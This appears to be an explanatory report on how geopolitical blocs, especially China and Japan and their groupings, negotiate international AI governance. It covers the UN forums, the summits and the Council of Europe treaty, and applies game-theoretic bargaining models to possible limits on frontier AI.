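# Geopolitical blocs in AI governance: China, Japan and the bargaining over international agreements

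## What blocs exist in AI governance, and where do they negotiate?

International AI governance consists of the agreements, principles and institutions through which states try to influence how companies and public authorities build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is less than ten years old, and nearly all of it is voluntary. States generally negotiate over it in groups, and China and Japan, the two largest economies in East Asia, usually sit in different ones. Japan belongs to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a larger body of mostly wealthy market economies. China belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and sides with the developing countries at the United Nations.

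A bloc is a group of states that regularly takes common positions in negotiations, whether or not it has a formal organisation. AI governance has three kinds of bloc: formal groups, UN negotiating groups and loose alignments.

Formal groups have fixed members and regular summits. The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since admitted several more states. Unlike the European Union, neither group can make law for its members. The EU also signs and ratifies treaties in its own name, so it takes part in some negotiations as a party.

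The main UN negotiating group is the Group of 77, which has kept its 1960s name but now has 134 members. It describes its purpose as promoting the economic interests of developing countries and strengthening their joint negotiating capacity. China is not a full member, as the World Economic Forum (2023) points out, but it aligns itself with the group, and the chair, which passes to a different country each January, speaks for "the Group of 77 and China". On paper the group is by far the strongest voting bloc at the UN, because its members make up more than two-thirds of the 193 member states and could carry any vote in the General Assembly, but they often split. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*. If those figures are right,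 the group's members cannot all have voted the same way.

Loose alignments have no permanent chair and sometimes no list of members. Diplomats speak of "like-minded countries", a phrase that appears in *AI Diplomacy*, the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' overview of Japan's work in this field. Some alignments form around a document. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. States join by signing a nonbinding declaration, which had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. Taiwan endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement.

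Other alignments form only for a single statement. In February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI, Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other states, including Australia, Canada and South Korea but not Japan. Ukraine joined this welcoming statement even though it had just abstained in the vote to protest a Russian nominee. Joining a shared statement is therefore weaker evidence of a bloc than repeatedly voting together.

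### Treaties, soft law and voting

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding in international law. Governments usually sign a treaty first, which signals an intention to join, and become bound by it when they later ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. The treaty takes effect only once enough of them have ratified. Soft law consists of principles, codes and declarations that states or companies accept without legal obligation. Governments can agree on it quickly and without their parliaments.

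The other distinction is between passing a text by majority vote and adopting it by consensus, which means without a vote. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that if 192 states agree on a text and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus.

A lone objector's power depends on the forum. In the General Assembly, it can force a vote but will lose. Under a strict consensus rule, like the one in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it can block the text. Even in the Assembly, delegations work hard to avoid a vote, because states that did not support a resolution are less likely to carry it out, and a nonbinding text relies mostly on general agreement for its influence. In the Assembly's 71st session, which opened in 2016, 247 of 330 resolutions passed by consensus, according to American Model United Nations' *Consensus Building at the United Nations*.

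### The forums

| Forum | Who sits in it | How it decides | Legal force of its texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Consensus where possible, otherwise a majority vote | Recommendations, apart from a few internal UN matters |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts in a personal capacity | The experts write their own report | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies, academics and civil society | Two Co-Chairs write a summary | None |
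| AI summits | States that the host invites | Each state chooses whether to endorse the declaration | Soft law |
| G7 | Seven states, with the EU taking part | All must agree | Soft law |
| OECD | 38 member states | All must agree | Soft law, in the case of its AI Principles |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that sign and ratify, and the EU | Each state decides for itself whether to join | Treaty, not yet in force |
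| US-China talks | Two governments | Both must agree | Whatever the two choose |

The General Assembly has the widest membership and little legal power. According to the United Nations' *About the General Assembly*, it needs a two-thirds majority for important questions such as peace and security, new members and the budget, and a simple majority for the rest. Its decisions bind states only on matters like the UN's budget, elections to UN bodies and the admission of members, and the rest are recommendations, according to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*. In 2024 it adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI by consensus, one in March on safe and trustworthy systems and one in July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. China and the G7 states co-sponsored both.

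The UN General Assembly can also create institutions. In August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither covers military AI, the subject that most divides the large powers.

The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year it issues a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it may assess evidence on AI's risks and benefits but not tell governments what to do about them. The Secretary-General picked the 40 candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa,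 a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The United States requested a vote on the appointments to the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI. Its representative objected to a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes alongside Russia and China, as the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported. The United States, the most powerful state in AI, could not stop the panel, though it does not have to heed the panel's work.

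The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries, and the second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. States did not negotiate a text in Geneva. Under resolution 79/325, the two Co-Chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, write a summary on their own responsibility. In the first summary, condensed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they reported "emerging convergence" in four areas, none of which involves limits on AI: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

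Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first. The governments' ranking is unsurprising in a forum where most countries are developing ones, but it may make a safety treaty hard to negotiate there.

The New York session has a somewhat stronger mandate. Its Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to both the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

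### Summits and clubs

Outside the UN, the AI summits have drawn the most attention. The United Kingdom held the first, on the safety of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France and India the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in Delhi in February 2026. The series has no charter and no permanent membership. Each host chooses the theme, and the titles have changed accordingly, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi. The host also chooses the guests, and these choices give it a good deal of influence over the summit's declaration. A government that dislikes the declaration can decline to sign it but cannot stop others from signing.

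The G7 and the OECD have smaller and more uniform memberships, so they can agree on more detail. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in 2019, and the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, under Japan's presidency in 2023. China belongs to neither body. Even like-minded members do not always sustain attention to what they have agreed. In May 2026, the G7 updated the Hiroshima process's reporting framework around the time of a meeting of its digital ministers. A month later, the leaders' texts from the summit at Évian in France did not mention the process, as Tanner and colleagues note.

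For its September 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that reported to the Secretary-General, counted how many states took part in a sample of seven AI governance initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. Of the 193 UN members, 118 took part in none of them. Only Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven.

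The gap is largely regional. The 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the group of Western European and similar states.

The lower figure is less significant than it seems, because one of the seven texts was a G7 statement and so no more than seven states could have joined them all. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, which had far broader support. Its count measured exclusion from smaller groups such as the G7 and G20, and the figure of 118 is hard to dispute as a measure of that. China endorsed the G20 principles as a G20 member but could not have joined a G7 text, so it is counted in neither figure.

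The same figure helps explain why developing countries want AI rules made at the UN. China agrees with them, and its ambassador in Geneva called the UN "the main channel" at the first Global Dialogue (Yan, 2026, *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue*). China is also building its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai.

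### The one treaty on AI, and what it leaves out

The only binding international agreement on how states must govern AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The 46 members drafted it with the EU and 11 other states, including Japan and the United States but not China.

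The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI had 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the list was the same in October. The signatories are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members and five other states: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China has not signed. The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature, and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Mills is therefore wrong to write that the United States has not signed. However, neither country has ratified the convention. Only the EU has, on 15 May 2026, and the convention is not yet in force.

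Uruguay's signature suggests that the blocs overlap, since Uruguay also spoke for the Group of 77 and China in the February 2026 debate on the scientific panel.

The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems respect principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. People whose rights a system significantly affects must be able to challenge its decisions and complain to an authority. Governments must assess the risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must be able to ban or suspend particular uses. A conference of the parties reviews how far they have met these requirements.

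The convention has wide exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For private companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's obligations directly and taking "other measures" to the same end. Norway has declared that it will apply the obligations directly, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act.

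These exemptions matter most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Private companies develop most of these models, and the main worries are about what developers build and how armies and security services use it. The convention barely covers either. No other treaty fills this gap by limiting how capable a frontier model may be or how much computing power may go into training it, or by requiring it to pass tests before release.

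The remaining forum, and the smallest, is direct talks between the United States and China. These talks need no voting rule because either side can end them, and they can produce anything from a joint statement to a treaty. They matter because the two countries have most of the world's large-scale AI computing power. According to an estimate in the UN panel's first report, cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. If both accepted a limit, it would cover about 90% of that capacity even if no other country signed. Other countries could cover at most about 10% without them.

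## How can a bloc change what a treaty says and who joins it?

Governments that want a treaty must agree on one text out of the many that would leave them all better off than no treaty, and then get one another to comply with it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that nearly all international cooperation involves both problems, whether the subject is weapons, trade or the environment.

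Blocs can affect these problems in five ways. Members that hold a common position have less room to make concessions. Under a consensus rule, any bloc can stop a text from being adopted. A bloc may count the benefits of restraint to all its members, while a single state would count only its own. Rival blocs may treat each other's gains as losses. And a bloc with its own forum loses less if the talks fail.

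### Less room to concede

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described diplomacy as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains both with foreign governments and with anyone at home who can block the result, such as legislators, ministries, armed forces or companies. Putnam calls approval at home ratification even where nobody holds a formal vote, so the idea also covers states that are not democracies. A negotiator's win-set is all the agreements that could win approval at home, and two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

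A large win-set makes a deal more likely, but it weakens the negotiator. If foreign counterparts know a government could accept worse terms, they will press for them. A negotiator with a small win-set can answer that the legislature would reject any further concession.

Suppose two governments, A and B, are bargaining over how many times a year inspectors may visit each other's data centres. A wants many visits and cannot get fewer than three accepted at home. B wants few and cannot get more than seven accepted. Any number from three to seven could pass. Now suppose B speaks for a bloc, and one of its partners refuses more than four. Only three or four visits remain possible, which suits B. If another partner refuses more than two, the win-sets no longer overlap and the talks fail. Putnam illustrates the same sequence with a government that gets better terms by requiring a larger majority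 for ratification, then causes deadlock by requiring unanimity.

A bloc whose members must all agree can accept only terms that every member can accept. Putnam gives the example of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, where changes to farm policy needed the consent of every member's minister, and each minister needed support at home. A bloc in which one leading state decides has more freedom, but its negotiator can less plausibly claim that the partners would object.

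Common positions are also hard to reopen. Putnam cites Henry Kissinger's remark that governments hesitate to risk a hard-won domestic consensus in an international forum, and the same probably applies to a consensus among ten or a hundred governments. If each member writes the part of the position it cares about most, the package is almost sure to be unacceptable to the other side, because, as Putnam notes, the group with the greatest interest in an issue tends to hold the most extreme view on it.

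A common position may be more useful to China than to Japan. Putnam argued that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship are less credible when they claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. A Chinese negotiator might instead cite the objections of partner states. Japanese negotiators have less need to do so, because Japan's practice of seeking broad agreement at home, which Putnam also mentions, already limits what they can accept. Either argument works only if the other side believes it. Negotiators have an incentive to understate what they could accept, and governments are poor judges of one another's internal politics.

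### A veto that members can share

Under a consensus rule, a text must fall within every participant's win-set, the set of agreements it would accept. A single state can block the text, but belonging to a bloc makes the veto easier to use. Fearon cites John Evans's history of the 1960s trade talks, in which Evans concluded that delay increases the political damage to any one state that appears to cause a failure. A state that objects along with thirty others suffers only part of that damage.

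When two blocs each have a veto, negotiators usually drop whatever either one rejects, which tends to leave a vague text. Governments that want a stricter treaty can write it among themselves and invite others to join later. The Council of Europe's convention on AI came about roughly in this way, without China. However, a stricter treaty may not bind the states whose conduct matters most.

Another option is a side payment, which is money, technology or a concession on another issue offered to win a state's agreement. Putnam advises judging such a payment by whom it persuades more than by its total value to the country that receives it. For example, the Carter White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty through the Senate. With a bloc that decides unanimously, the equivalent is to find the reluctant member and learn what would change its mind.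 A general offer to the whole bloc may cost far more and still fail to persuade that member.

### Holding out, and having somewhere else to go

Even when both blocs want an agreement, they may want different ones. Suppose each has its own rules for testing AI models and would prefer that both use them, but would rather adopt the other's rules than live with two incompatible sets. Game theorists call this a mixed-motive coordination game. Textbooks long called it "the battle of the sexes", as *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle* (Farrell, 2024) explains.

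Farrell connects the game to Jack Knight's argument that power shapes social rules more than most economists think. Stephen Krasner made a similar case about diplomacy in a 1991 study of global communications. He held that states struggle over which agreement to choose more often than over cheating, and that powerful states get their way. Fearon accepted Krasner's point about power but argued that states usually face both problems, because they still have to enforce a deal after fighting over its terms.

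In Fearon's model, two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they wait. Fearon calls a state more powerful on an issue if it loses less from having no agreement. When neither state knows how much the other is losing, the more powerful one holds out longer and gets the deal it prefers.

The model also gives an average delay for the case where both know the costs:

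average delay = (x − y) ÷ r(1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))

Here x − y is the difference between a state's better and worse deal, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the yearly rate at which governments discount the future. In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10%. In the slowest bargaining the model allows, the average delay is then one year, and the chance of a deal within that year is about 63%.

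A rival forum can reduce what a bloc loses when there is no agreement. If the bloc can already get some of what it wants, such as shared standards or access to chips, from its own organisation, it has less reason to give way elsewhere. In Fearon's example, halving both costs of having no agreement to 2.5 doubles the average delay to two years. Putnam similarly concluded that the less people at home lose when talks fail, the fewer deals they will accept.

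Halving r to 5% also doubles the delay, because states that care more about the future bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time. This was Fearon's most surprising result, since earlier scholars had expected such states to cooperate more easily out of fear of retaliation for cheating. Fearon agreed that these states find agreements easier to keep. But the more durable governments expect an AI treaty to be, the longer they may argue over it. This result is less certain when governments can propose compromises, since the model includes only two possible deals and theorists disagree about what happens with many.

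Political scientists call it forum shopping when a government takes an issue to the institution whose members and rules favour its position. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied governments that could bring a trade complaint under a regional agreement, at the World Trade Organization, or not at all. Busch argued that they consider both the ruling they are likely to get and where the precedent would help them later or let other members use it against them. A government might therefore avoid a forum where it would win the current case.

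Governments also shop for forums in which to write rules. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, found that overlapping institutions affect the choice of venue, the negotiation and the enforcement of the result. De Bièvre and Thomann (2010), in *Forum Shopping in the Global Intellectual Property Rights Regime*, described governments pursuing patent and copyright rules across bodies for intellectual property, trade, food and health. For AI rules, governments can similarly choose among the General Assembly, the G7, the OECD and China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Busch's reasoning suggests that a government confident in its practices would want a precedent in the widest forum, while one that fears being held to the rule would prefer a small club or none.

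Rival forums can also lead a state to soften its position. When many states negotiate, one that holds out risks the others making a deal without it. Fearon's example is the 1980s talks on the European single market, when France and Germany threatened to form their own free-trade area whenever talks with Britain stalled. The threat works on states the others can do without. A limit on frontier AI would mean little without the United States or China, so neither has much to fear from exclusion. Japan and most members of the G77 have more to fear.

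### Ten states acting singly

Once a text exists, each state decides whether to join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) stressed that no third party can enforce such agreements, so they must be self-enforcing, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Barrett found that they achieve little when many countries share the environmental resource.

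In a simple example, ten identical states can each restrain themselves, for instance by not training AI models above a certain size. A state that does so loses 3.5 but makes everyone safer, which is worth 1 to each of the ten states, itself included. If all ten restrain themselves, each gets 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, for a total of 65. If none does, each gets 0. But a state acting alone would lose 3.5 and gain only 1, so each does nothing.

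*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives a rule for how many states will sign an agreement. Each state first chooses whether to join. The members then decide together whether to restrain themselves, while each outsider decides alone. Barrett assumes for the sake of argument that members always comply. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. In this example, the cost is 3.5 and the benefit is 1, so the agreement has four members.

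With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one leaves, the other three would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by carrying on, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0. Each member is therefore better off staying. A fifth state is better off outside, where it gets 4 from the four members' restraint without restraining itself. If it joined, it would get 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. Outsiders get eight times as much as members, so every state would rather be an outsider while four others are members.

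The same rule gives a discouraging result when the cost of restraint changes:

| Cost of restraint | Stable members | Total gain from the agreement | Total gain if all ten restrain | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | 90% |

Treaty membership falls from nearly everyone to a few as the potential gains grow. This is because a low cost lets a small group profit from going ahead without the rest, and outsiders stay out because they know the group will do so.

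Negotiators often try to solve this with a minimum participation clause, which lets a treaty take effect only once a set number or list of states has joined. A clause requiring all ten states would not credibly threaten each one with getting 0 instead of 6.5 if it refused to join. If nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine would get 5.5 each by going ahead and nothing by giving up, so they would have good reason to rewrite the clause, and the tenth could expect them to. The highest credible requirement in this example is four states. Barrett observes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires. He infers that the clause usually serves to coordinate states that are already willing to join, and does little to deter free riders.

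Later work is somewhat more hopeful about how many countries will sign. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider politicians who want future governments to act sustainably but are reluctant to show restraint while in office themselves. Such politicians can use a treaty to commit their own country, and more of them sign than Barrett's reasoning would suggest. The effect is strongest where politics is unstable and polarised and where one country's conduct has limited effects on others. The last condition fits frontier AI poorly if its main dangers cross borders. Barrett's model also has only one agreement, whereas *Self-Enforcing Climate Coalitions for Farsighted Countries* models states that foresee how others will respond to their decisions, and works out how many separate coalitions they will form.

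### Two blocs of five

The ten states could instead form two blocs of five, with each bloc deciding for all its members. A member that restrains itself still gives up 3.5, but the bloc counts the benefit to all five members, which totals 5, so the bloc gains 1.5. Each bloc would therefore have every member restrain itself, whatever the other bloc did, and all ten states would get 6.5 without a treaty between the blocs.

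So blocs can help by turning a problem with ten free riders into one with two large players, each big enough to care about most of the good it does. This works only if the blocs are large enough. A bloc of three counts a benefit of only 3 against the cost of 3.5, so it would do nothing unprompted. If the ten states formed one bloc of four and two of three, only the bloc of four would restrain itself.

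So far, the example has assumed that each bloc cares only about its own gains. Rivals usually also care how much the other side benefits, which is called a concern with relative gains. Suppose each bloc adds up its members' gains and subtracts a share, α, of the rival's total gain. If α is 0, the bloc ignores the rival's gain, and if α is 1, it counts each point the rival gains as a point lost.

When one member restrains itself, its own bloc still gains 1.5, but the rival gains 5 as well. The bloc values the result at 1.5 − 5α. This is positive only while α is below 0.3. The table gives the value that a bloc places on each outcome when all five of its members act together:

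| α | Both blocs restrain | Only this bloc restrains | Only the rival restrains | Neither restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 26 | 2.5 | 23.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 16.25 | −5 | 21.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.25 | −15 | 18.25 | 0 |

When α is 0.2, a bloc does better by restraining itself whatever its rival does. At 0.5, both blocs still much prefer mutual restraint to none, but each would do even better by cheating while the other complied, with a payoff of 21.25 instead of 16.25. This prisoner's dilemma lasts until α reaches 1, when mutual restraint is worth no more than none and the blocs have nothing to gain by negotiating it.

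Mild rivalry is therefore harmless in this example, but moderate rivalry makes a treaty necessary. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If restraint meant a loss of only 1 instead of 3.5, each member's restraint would gain its bloc 4, and α could rise to 0.8 before cheating became advantageous.

Fearon would object to treating rivalry as a simple preference. He argues that states worry about a rival's gains because the rival might later use them to threaten or extort. This worry blocks a deal only if the states cannot promise not to exploit a future advantage and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance between them. In the example, the blocs can divide the gains this way, because mutual restraint gives each of them 32.5. With AI they might well be unable to, because nobody can measure exactly what an equal limit would do to two countries with different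 chips, companies and armed forces.

Fearon also warns that hard bargaining does not always reflect concern about relative gains. Studies by Joseph Grieco and Michael Mastanduno showed the United States, the European Community and Japan all seeking the better share in trade deals, but Fearon found little evidence in these studies that any of them feared military threats or extortion. The governments wanted more for their own industries, which is ordinary bargaining. Side payments can often settle such disputes, but they help much less when a government fears what its rival will become.

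### How quickly the other side would find out

When α is between 0.3 and 1, a treaty depends on verification, the means of checking that parties comply. In Fearon's model, a party that cheats gains until the other side notices, then loses the benefits of cooperation. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the size of the gain, how much governments care about the future and how long detection takes.

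Fearon's formula gives the longest time that cheating could go undetected with an agreement between the two blocs still holding. If both discount the future by 10% a year and cooperation ends for good once either discovers a violation, the limit is 14 years with α at 0.5 and two years with α at 0.9. The limit falls because stronger rivalry raises the reward for cheating and lowers the value of the deal that the cheat stands to lose.

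Those figures are probably too generous for AI, because they assume that the cheated bloc can retaliate effectively whenever it discovers the violation. Fearon notes that retaliation may fail when a violation shifts the future balance of power, since the violator may by then be too strong to punish. If a few months of secret training gave one side a lasting lead, the other would need to detect the training within weeks.

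Governments that think they could not detect cheating have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon predicts that they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague texts or not negotiate at all. He finds this pattern in the Cold War, when serious arms control had to wait until each side could observe violations from outside the other's territory. The voluntary declarations that make up most of AI governance fit this prediction, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that few governments want binding limits yet.

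### Members of a bloc can cheat too

The two-bloc example treats each bloc as one decision-maker, but real blocs rarely act as one. When all ten states restrain themselves, each gets 6.5. A single member that quietly stopped would save 3.5 and lose only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint, so it would get 9. Every member has this incentive, whatever its bloc decides. Grouping states together therefore moves the free-rider problem inside the bloc, where members must be held in place by shared law, a dominant partner, or trade and protection that they would lose by leaving. The EU has courts for this purpose, but the G7, BRICS and the G77 do not.

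Putnam made the same criticism of treating even one state as a single actor. In his main case, a 1978 summit in Bonn, Japan promised faster growth as part of a wider bargain. Its finance ministry resisted, but the trade ministry, business groups and some politicians already wanted the policy and used American pressure to get it.

A bloc with such divisions may be easier to bargain with than a united one, provided that it does not need unanimity. Suppose that 45% of the people whose approval counts like deal A but would rather have no deal than B, another 45% like B but would rather have no deal than A, and the last 10% would accept either. Both deals can win 55%. If instead 90% want A and reject B, only A can pass, and a foreign government that wants B cannot get it approved.

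### Which states join

The other doubtful assumption is that the ten states are alike. Barrett acknowledges that this is a simplification, but it omits the main feature of frontier AI, which is that very few states can build it.

Suppose instead that one state in each bloc builds all its bloc's frontier AI. Its restraint now has the same total effect as restraint by all five members, so it gives up 17.5 and each of the ten states gains 5. The total gain if both leading states restrain themselves is still 65, but it is distributed very differently. Each leader gets 10 − 17.5 = −7.5, and each of the other eight states gets 10. Those eight would not reduce the danger by signing a treaty, but they could compensate the leaders. A leader's four partners gain 40 between them, and 7.5 of that would cover its loss. They could offer money, market access, chips or support on another issue.

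How much the smaller states matter depends on how much the leaders would lose by holding back. If each leader would lose less than 5, both would hold back unprompted. Between 5 and 10, a deal with each other would benefit both, and they would need only a way to verify it. Above 10, they would refuse even a perfectly verified deal unless others offered them enough in return. Rivalry between the leaders would lower both thresholds.

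The number of signatories can be a misleading measure of a treaty's effect. After about 150 countries signed the 1992 conventions on climate change and biological diversity, the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, asked whether they had achieved full cooperation or had merely written down what they would have done anyway. Most signatories to a frontier AI treaty might also have no frontier AI development to restrain.

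## What does China want from international AI rules?

A treaty on frontier AI would mean little without China. In a series of texts published since October 2023, Beijing has repeatedly made four demands: the United Nations should be the main channel for AI rules, each state should choose its own path, developing countries should get access to the technology, and no group of countries should shut others out. Chinese technical bodies have also written increasingly about the danger of losing control of AI. China's main international proposals do not include a cap on a model's capabilities or the computing power used to train it.

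### Six texts of unequal weight

| Date | Text | Who adopted it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Chinese government | General principles |
| July 2024 | Resolution on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly, by consensus | Help for developing countries |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China, at a conference in Shanghai | Practical cooperation, alongside the proposal for WAICO |
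| July 2026 | Position paper on cyber governance | Chinese government, for a UN meeting | A worldwide testing standard for large models |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | A Chinese standards committee | More on AI agents and on AI that improves itself |
| October 2026 | Xiong'an Vision | Participants in a Chinese conference | Very little |

The Initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023 already set out most of China's position. In it, China opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies, called for AI to remain under human control, and supported UN discussions on an international institution for AI. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, Xiao (2026) calls the Initiative the "normative foundation" of China's approach and describes the 2025 Action Plan as a move towards practical work on skills, technical exchanges and standards. Xiao, a vice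 dean at Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, was writing for CGTN, a state broadcaster.

Of the six, only the 2024 resolution needed the agreement of other governments, including the United States, so it is the best guide to how much of China's position everyone can accept. It excludes military AI, and on trade restrictions it calls only for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which each side can interpret as it likes.

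The Xiong'an Vision deserves the least weight. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs hosted the forum, and nearly 400 politicians, academics and business people attended, according to *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026). They were not negotiating for their governments. The full text, published on the People's Daily website (人民网, *2026全球治理论坛（雄安）发布《论坛愿景文件》*, 2026), praises Xi's ideas on global governance and thanks the hosts. This makes it good evidence of what the hosts wanted to hear, but not of what foreign governments think.

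### The constant demands

Chinese officials keep calling the UN the "main channel". Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, did so at a briefing in July 2026 (China Daily, 2026), as did Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, in September (Xinhua, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism*, 2026).

Beijing risks little by giving this support at present, because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and its resolutions on AI are not binding. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that China prefers UN processes run by governments to those that give companies and civil society a larger role, such as the Internet Governance Forum. Caster was one of three experts who contributed to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

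Some Chinese scholars doubt that the UN can move fast enough. In CGAIG's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a journal from a research centre at Fudan University, Li Yan calls the UN the most universal and authoritative platform, but describes a widening gap between accelerating AI and institutions that advance gradually and by consensus. Li, who is at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, proposes using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", and defining risk thresholds and red lines scientifically. This approach would allow a few states to reach a narrow agreement before the rest join.

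The demand for sovereign equality is clearest in the 2026 position paper that Chinese diplomats submitted to a UN meeting on digital security. According to *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026), the diplomats wrote that countries have a right to choose their own AI products and path of AI development, and that nobody should force them to take sides. In practice, this covers a foreign government's right to buy Chinese models despite American objections and China's right to regulate AI at home as it sees fit.

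Zhang Linghan, a law dean at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Tao and Sun that China's approach to digital sovereignty centers on balancing security and development. Caster thinks this approach means deferring to state control of information and pushing aside international human rights law. If Caster is right, China is unlikely to join a treaty built on human rights, such as the Council of Europe's convention. A treaty limited to the dangers of frontier models would avoid much of this dispute. It would still need verification, and a government that insists on sovereignty can agree to inspections but will probably resist broad ones.

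The same paper contains China's most concrete proposal, a global standard and system for testing how much cybersecurity risk large AI models pose. Tao and Sun's account doesn't specify who would run the tests or whether Chinese developers would have to submit their models. The proposal would still require states to accept a common standard, which most of the other texts don't, and each bloc would presumably want its own standard adopted.

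### Access, and the problem with open models

China's demand for access to technology has the widest appeal. Moses Jeres, of Zambia's UN mission, said at Fu's briefing that computing power was still the binding constraint for most African countries. American policy has made China's case easier to argue. Tao and Sun, citing Reuters, report that on 12 June 2026 the US government moved to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, and that the company then abruptly suspended access to them worldwide.

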